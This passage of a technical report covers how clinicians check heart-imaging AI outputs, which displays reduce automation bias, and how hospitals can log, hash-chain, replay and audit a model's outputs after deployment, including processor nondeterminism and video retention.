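A fall from 24 to 22 could also be chance. If the reader caught three errors only with the trace and five only without it, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −19 to +9 percentage points, so the study can't show whether the trace does harm. A study with a single reader would need roughly 150 cases in which the AI is wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of ten points. Adding readers reduces that number, but only to a limited extent, because readers tend to miss the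 same errors.

### What the screen should show

Display choices change how much checking a reader does, though the evidence for most of them is thin.

**Reviewers should see the recording before the overlay.** In the sleep study, arousal counts were closer to the original annotations when scorers finished their own reading before seeing the AI's suggestions. Most scorers still preferred to have the AI from the start, which was also faster. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* required six intensive-care doctors to record their own reading of each chest X-ray before the heatmap appeared. Without such a rule, people may start with the overlay. The radiologists in the mammography study often opened the heatmap before looking at the AI's suggestion. In the constructed case, the cardiologist who signs the report should enter her own estimate first.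 For a doctor on a ward round, the software can at least play the loop once without an outline.

**Limiting the evidence shown.** Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour and then an enhanced map. The British clinicians interviewed about ECGs also warned against adding to their mental workload. But the radiologists who gained from a heatmap plus a certainty score did better with both than with one, so the number of items isn't the only thing that matters. One link per recording is a sensible start for the constructed case, with the rest of the evidence available to a second reader in one click.

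Two small studies in the review found ways to limit automation bias. One gave ten clinicians the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and they became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both methods make the reader compare alternatives. For the constructed patient, the screen could show evidence against the output by putting a normal QRS duration beside the sluggish front wall, provided that the ECG really shows one. Readers may start to reject correct outputs because every case now comes with an objection, so the report has to keep the top row of the results table.

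The display should link the video and the waveform, so that when the reader stops the loop at frame 28, a cursor marks the same instant on the ECG. This is the display choice most specific to models that combine recordings, and none of these studies tested it. The sleep scorers saw all their signals on one time axis in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. A developer could test linked playback by shifting the ECG by 0.4 seconds in some cases and counting how many readers notice with and without the link.

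Software might eventually do part of the checking. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) argues that a hospital needs a warning that a particular prediction is probably wrong before anyone knows the right answer, but says there is little evidence that heatmaps can provide one.

### From readers to patients

Results from a reader study may not carry over to a hospital. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only four tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during the Covid-19 pandemic, and did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to distrust the AI or stopped looking at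 the explanations.

Evidence about patient outcomes is rarer still. Lunde (2026) checked all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. He could link 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. This kind of search can miss trials that don't name the device, but it would have to miss hundreds for such evidence to be common.

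*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies that compared models combining several kinds of data with single-source models. None tested its model prospectively, yet well over 80% claimed that it could be clinically useful or would improve care. Only 3.7% of the older studies and an estimated 7.2% of the recent ones checked what happens when a whole input is missing.

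Outcome trials are rare partly because they need so many patients, as the numbers in the constructed study show. If the AI is wrong for 20% of patients and the trace lowers the share of errors clinicians catch from 60% to 55%, one more patient in 100 leaves with an uncaught error. A trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more if only some of the errors led to harm. Researchers can look for the same effect in a reader study with a few hundred stored cases, before any patient is exposed to it.

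## Logging and replaying a case after deployment

Once a model is in use, some wrong outputs will get past clinicians, and the hospital may not find out for months. Suppose the doctor in the constructed case starts heart-failure drugs because of the model's output of 0.82, and a scan eight months later shows the patient's heart pumps normally. An investigator then has to replay the case from the records the software saved on the day it produced that output.

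### What to keep

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog and reports on four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. Each run of a model gets one record with nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The software creates the record when the run starts, so even a failed run has a record.

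For large inputs such as images, MedLog stores an identifier instead of the data. If someone has since replaced the file in the archive, the identifier leads to the wrong data and nothing warns the investigator. The log therefore also needs a hash of each file, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash. The constructed case needs these records:

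| Record | In the constructed case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings | Identifiers and hashes of the loop, ECG and X-ray | Nobody can tell whether the archived files are the ones the model received |
| Processing map | Every step and setting, with hashes of the final arrays | A changed crop looks like a changed model |
| Model | Weights, software versions, processor type and numerical precision | The rerun tests a different model |
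| Settings | The threshold for a warning, and the filler for missing inputs | Nobody can explain why a warning appeared |
| Random choices | Seeds, and the frames or files that the software chose | The rerun uses different data |
| Generated text | The complete prompt, every tool call with its response, and the draft | The investigator has to generate a new draft, which may differ |
| Display and response | The screen, the links the doctor opened, and what she ordered | A fault in the display looks like a fault in her judgement |

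The log should hold both the seed, which is the starting number for a random-number generator, and the resulting choices, because a later software version may produce different choices from the same seed. The FHIR Provenance record can hold some of this information, but HL7's draft guide makes it optional.

The log should record the doctor's response to an alert in more detail than a yes or no. In the Vietnamese deployment, the software recorded an alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise. An alert that a doctor read and rightly dismissed without clicking would therefore count as ignored.

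If a hospital saves only alarming outputs, investigators can't replay the cases that the system missed. The Vietnamese system had this limitation because it created a record only when the predicted probability of severe tetanus passed 50%. The Swiss system recorded a prediction every five minutes, whatever the result. Its records showed that the predicted risk of circulatory failure fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last laboratory result aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A log of only high scores would have left out these cases.

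### Chaining the hashes

A list of hashes protects the recordings only if nobody can secretly change the list. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a standard function such as SHA-256, which gives a code of 64 characters. With invented codes of four characters, the constructed case might leave these entries:

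| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three inputs received, with their hashes | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | Output 0.82 | 3f9a | c71e |
| 3 | Doctor opens the result | c71e | 08d4 |

If someone changes 0.82 to 0.42 in entry 2, its content no longer gives the hash c71e. Replacing that hash breaks the link in entry 3, so the person would also have to recalculate every later hash. An administrator with full access could do that, or could delete the last few entries without breaking any links. The hospital should therefore regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party, such as a timestamping service.

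*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines signatures, outside timestamps and a related kind of log to protect records of AI agents. It detected all three kinds of tampering tested. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. These methods can show that a record hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that it was true at the time.

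Hashes can also raise false alarms. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a patient's name in a DICOM file, the file's hash changes even though every pixel stays the same. The software should store one hash for the whole file and another for the pixels or voltages inside it.

### Replaying the constructed case

The investigator could work through the case like this:

1. Stop any scheduled deletion of the patient's recordings and logs.
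2. Check the hash chain, then fetch the loop, ECG and X-ray and compare their hashes with the log.
3. Rebuild the model's input from the processing map: 32 frames, 8 seconds of ECG and the cropped X-ray. Compare the hashes of these arrays too.
4. Load the saved weights and software on the same type of processor. Run 100 reference cases, which the developer stored with their outputs at release, to confirm that the set-up works.
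5. Run the patient's case ten times.
6. Open the saved screen and list what the doctor looked at and ordered.
7. Change one thing at a time, such as the outline in frame 28, to find what made the output wrong.

Suppose that step 5 gives 0.80 instead of 0.82. The combination of checks narrows down the cause:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The ten reruns range from 0.78 to 0.84 | A random choice that the log doesn't contain |
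| Every rerun gives 0.80, and the array hashes differ | A changed file or processing step, such as a new video decoder |
| The arrays match, but the hash of the weights differs | A different model version |
| Arrays and weights match, and the reference cases have shifted too | A different processor or software library |
| Everything matches, and the reference cases return their old values | The log doesn't fully describe the run that gave 0.82 |

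If the model adds one score per modality, comparing the original and replayed scores shows which modality changed. The original sum was 1.5, and the replayed probability of 0.80 corresponds to a sum of about 1.39. If the ECG score is still 0.8 and the X-ray score is still 0.2, but the video score is 1.79 instead of 1.9, the fault is in the video branch or its input.

A change in the score on a rerun matters clinically only if it crosses a warning threshold. If the logged score was 0.82 and the rerun returns 0.80, the doctor would have seen a warning either way with a threshold of 0.50, but with a threshold of 0.81 she would have seen one only at 0.82. A rerun that returns exactly 0.82 shows that the record is good enough to reproduce the score, but the score can still be wrong about the patient.

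### Differences between processors

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. Different types of graphics processor (GPU), the chips that run most large models, often add in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, using three language models that always chose the most probable next word. With 16-bit numbers, 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the set of questions, got a different text on at least one pair of GPU types. Calculating in 32 bits reduced the share to about 0.5% or less, and fixing the order of most additions left only one problem that differed.

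Their measurements also help interpret the 0.80. With 16-bit numbers, changing the GPU typically shifted the gap between the two leading options by 0.063. For a model with two possible answers, that gap is the log-odds. The drop from 1.5 to 1.39 is less than twice that shift, so rounding could explain it. With 32-bit numbers, the typical shift was at most 0.00004. The drop is thousands of times larger than that, so an investigator should look for another cause. The comparison is rough because a heart model is a different kind of network, so the reference cases are a better guide.

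Medical models have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran a medical language model in a standard set-up and then split it across two GPUs. The output changed for 25.5% of 48,622 ordinary exam questions and for 45.8% of a second set, though a changed output isn't necessarily wrong. They also made image models disagree in 21% to 98% of tests by searching for tiny alterations to each image that would cause disagreement, so these rates don't apply to ordinary scans.

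Evidence from medical images is more reassuring. *The NCI Imaging Data Commons as a platform for reproducible research* (2023) describes repeated runs of two experiments on tissue images. AUC varied by up to 0.045 in the experiment that included training, but by no more than 0.001 when the researchers applied the trained model to new images. Retraining with the same procedure gives a different model, so an investigator needs the original weights. Even when AUC is stable, results for individual patients can change.

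### Sampling and agents

Generative models often choose each word at random from the probable ones, so rerunning a drafted report once proves little. In a Californian hospital, Noori and colleagues compared a language model's repeated answers to the same questions about the same patients. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% when the question was whether the patient had severe sepsis.

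Saving the seed helps only with this kind of randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server often processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) also warns that a seed doesn't guarantee an exact repeat.

A more reliable method is to save every response and play it back. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that hashes each request to a model or tool and, during a replay, returns the saved response whose request has the same hash. This reconstructs what happened without calling the model again. A replay needs the tools' responses as well as the model's. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system replayed the model's responses but not the tools', and only two of ten workloads that used tools finished.

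Playing back saved responses can't show what the model would have done with different inputs. If the investigator removes the ECG from the request, no saved response matches, and a live model has to process the new request. A full investigation therefore needs both the saved responses and a working copy of the model.

The log should contain the complete text that the model received, not just the prompt template, because a template can insert small details that change the output on a rerun. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's template automatically inserted the date. Running the same test on a different day changed up to 37.6% of the outputs that would otherwise have matched.

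### When another company changes the model

Many products send their requests to a model on another company's servers. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" referred to several versions with different behaviour. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, researchers gave GPT-4 the same clinical task at three dates between September 2023 and April 2025, and its sensitivity and specificity differed significantly. These models are old, but any supplier can still change a model without changing its name.

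The log should record the exact model version, if the supplier reveals it. Once the supplier withdraws that version, the investigator can play back the old responses but can't test what caused them. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests that hospitals reduce this risk by running an open model themselves. Otherwise, the contract should require the supplier to keep the version available, or place a copy with a third party, for as long as the hospital keeps the logs.

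### How long to keep video

A hash can show that someone altered a video, but it can't restore one that someone deleted. For the constructed model this is easy to solve, because a 2-second loop, a 10-second ECG and one X-ray take up little space and belong in the medical record anyway. Continuous room video, which systems like TRACER search, is much harder to keep. At an assumed 4 megabits a second, one camera produces:

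4,000,000 × 86,400 / 8 = 43.2 billion bytes, or about 43 GB a day

Two cameras in one room would fill about 2.6 terabytes in 30 days. The loss of privacy may matter more than the storage, since the cameras also record visitors, staff and undressed patients.

Hospitals that film operations often delete the video quickly. *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a Houston hospital with four cameras in each of 15 operating rooms. The hospital keeps video for at most 30 days and audio for at most 7, and neither becomes part of the permanent medical record. Only three senior staff may view recordings of the operation itself, and the surgeon learns of every viewing. According to *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room*, an Amsterdam hospital's system films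 only between the safety checks at the start and end of an operation, then removes personal identifiers and encrypts the data.

In *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room*, 62.3% of the surgeons, gynaecologists, urologists and residents surveyed didn't know how long their institution kept video. About half of those who did know reported 90 days or less. If a hospital keeps its logs for the six months that the EU's AI Act will require but its video for only 30 days, each log entry will refer to deleted video for about five months.

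A hospital has three main options for one camera. The figures assume that the model cites 20 minutes a day and that the random sample is 5% of the rest:

| What the hospital keeps | Storage per day | What an investigator can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43 GB | Only what the camera missed |
| Cited segments | 0.6 GB | Every event that the model overlooked |
| Cited segments and a random sample | 2.7 GB | Most of the events that the model overlooked |

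Keeping only the segments the model cited is the most misleading choice, because reviewers can check them for false alarms but can't see what the model missed in the rest of the video. Rerunning the model on those segments isn't a true replay either, since the original run used the whole video.

The random sample lets a hospital estimate how often the model misses something, but any particular missed minute has only a 5% chance of being in it. The sample also has to come from the whole recording, because checking only detected events can't by itself reveal undetected ones. In Houston, experts checked a random 10% of the events the system had detected. The system's event times were typically 6 to 17 seconds off, so each cited segment should include at least a minute on either side.

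The best compromise is to keep everything for 30 days, then delete all but the cited segments and the random sample. An incident report within the 30 days should stop the deletion for that patient. If an error is discovered after eight months, the crucial footage will still often be missing, and the investigator should acknowledge that in the report.

### A routine audit

Hospitals should test their records before an incident occurs. Software can check every hash and rerun the reference cases each month. People should review a random sample of real cases and count a failure if a link opens the wrong place, a missing input has no warning, or a rerun falls outside the tolerance the developer set before release.

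A sample of 300 is a reasonable start. If 1% of cases were faulty, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so finding none puts the 95% upper bound on the fault rate at about 1%. For a hospital with 20,000 outputs a year, that still allows up to 200 faulty records. One failure in the sample raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A clean overall result can hide a problem in a small group, so the audit should look separately at cases with missing inputs and at each type of device. In this constructed example, the groups don't overlap:

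| Group | Cases in a random 300 | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs present, standard scanner | 240 | 1.2% |
| X-ray missing | 30 | 9.5% |
| ECG lead unusable | 15 | 18% |
| Handheld scanner | 15 | 18% |

Adding 120 cases to bring each small group up to 60 would lower the bound for each to about 5%. The audit would then cover 420 cases and take 35 hours at five minutes a case.

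Any of these findings should trigger a full investigation:

- harm to a patient that may be linked to the output, or an output attached to the wrong patient;
- a hash mismatch or a changed rerun that nobody can explain;
- three failures in a group of 60, which would happen by chance in only about 2% of audits if the true rate were 1%;
- a change in the reference cases without an announced update;
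- a doubling in the share of outputs with a missing input.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, advises laboratories to distinguish a supplier's model updates from local changes such as new analysers, because they may need different checks. The same distinction applies to heart models. Rerunning the reference cases can reveal an unannounced model update, but not a problem with a new ultrasound machine, because the stored recordings all come from earlier machines. After a hospital buys a new machine, the next audit should therefore include at least 60 cases from it.
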